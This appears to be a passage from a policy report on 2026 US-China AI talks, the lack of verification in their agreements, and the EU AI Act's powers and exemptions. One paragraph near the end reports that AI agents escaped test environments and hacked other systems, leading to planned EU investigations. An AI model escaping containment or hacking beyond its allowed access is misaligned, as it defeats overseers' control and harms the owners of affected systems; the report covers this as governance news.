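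On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing or pacing the automation of AI research. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was addressed only to that government and did not commit any company to admit inspectors. Amodo, which has an interest because it builds such tools, takes the request to mean verification technology. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged Presidents Trump and Xi to use their September meeting to gain time for safety work and to issue a joint statement afterwards.

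Others suggested smaller steps. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries would work on the problem side by side. This requires much less trust than a treaty. IFP, another American think tank, wanted the two governments to use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

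At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They also promised to work faster on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In its announcement, the White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government's version used "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

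The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own problems. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Like the missile launch notices that the United States and Russia exchange, a warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not let either side check that the other was obeying a limit. There was also no limit to check, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

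Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing a test method could be a useful start, because inspectors would eventually need tests that both sides accepted. But each country would still test its own models and decide what to reveal.

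The presidents met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He mentioned other safeguards but no inspections. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

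This understanding extends a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested as a basis for wider military talks. The understanding would be extremely hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile launch but cannot show whether an officer considered the order or just accepted a computer's recommendation. Inspectors would need to see command software and watch staff use it, which would expose some of the most secret information either military has.

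None of the steps the two governments took in 2026 includes verification. The staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft treaty puts a joint declaration by the leaders in the first stage, secure channels between officials in the second, and binding limits, along with tests of the methods to verify them, in the third. The two governments have carried out parts of the first two stages. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

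### European officials and American models

The European Union already has some power to examine the leading developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

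Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and ask for access to a model, including its source code. The law covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so American and Chinese developers face the same rules as a French one. The EU's power over American companies comes from the size of its market rather than from a treaty, so a country with few customers could not easily copy it.

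Two exceptions limit how far the AI Act could bind the leading powers. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a very powerful model in the United States and use it only internally, and European officials might have no right to examine it.

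The second exception may soon be tested. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such tests from the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

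European officials can ask what a company's model does, but they have no right to count the chips in a Texas data centre or to enter an American or Chinese government laboratory. A developer that objects strongly enough can also stop selling in Europe. It would lose customers but escape most of the Commission's power over its new models.
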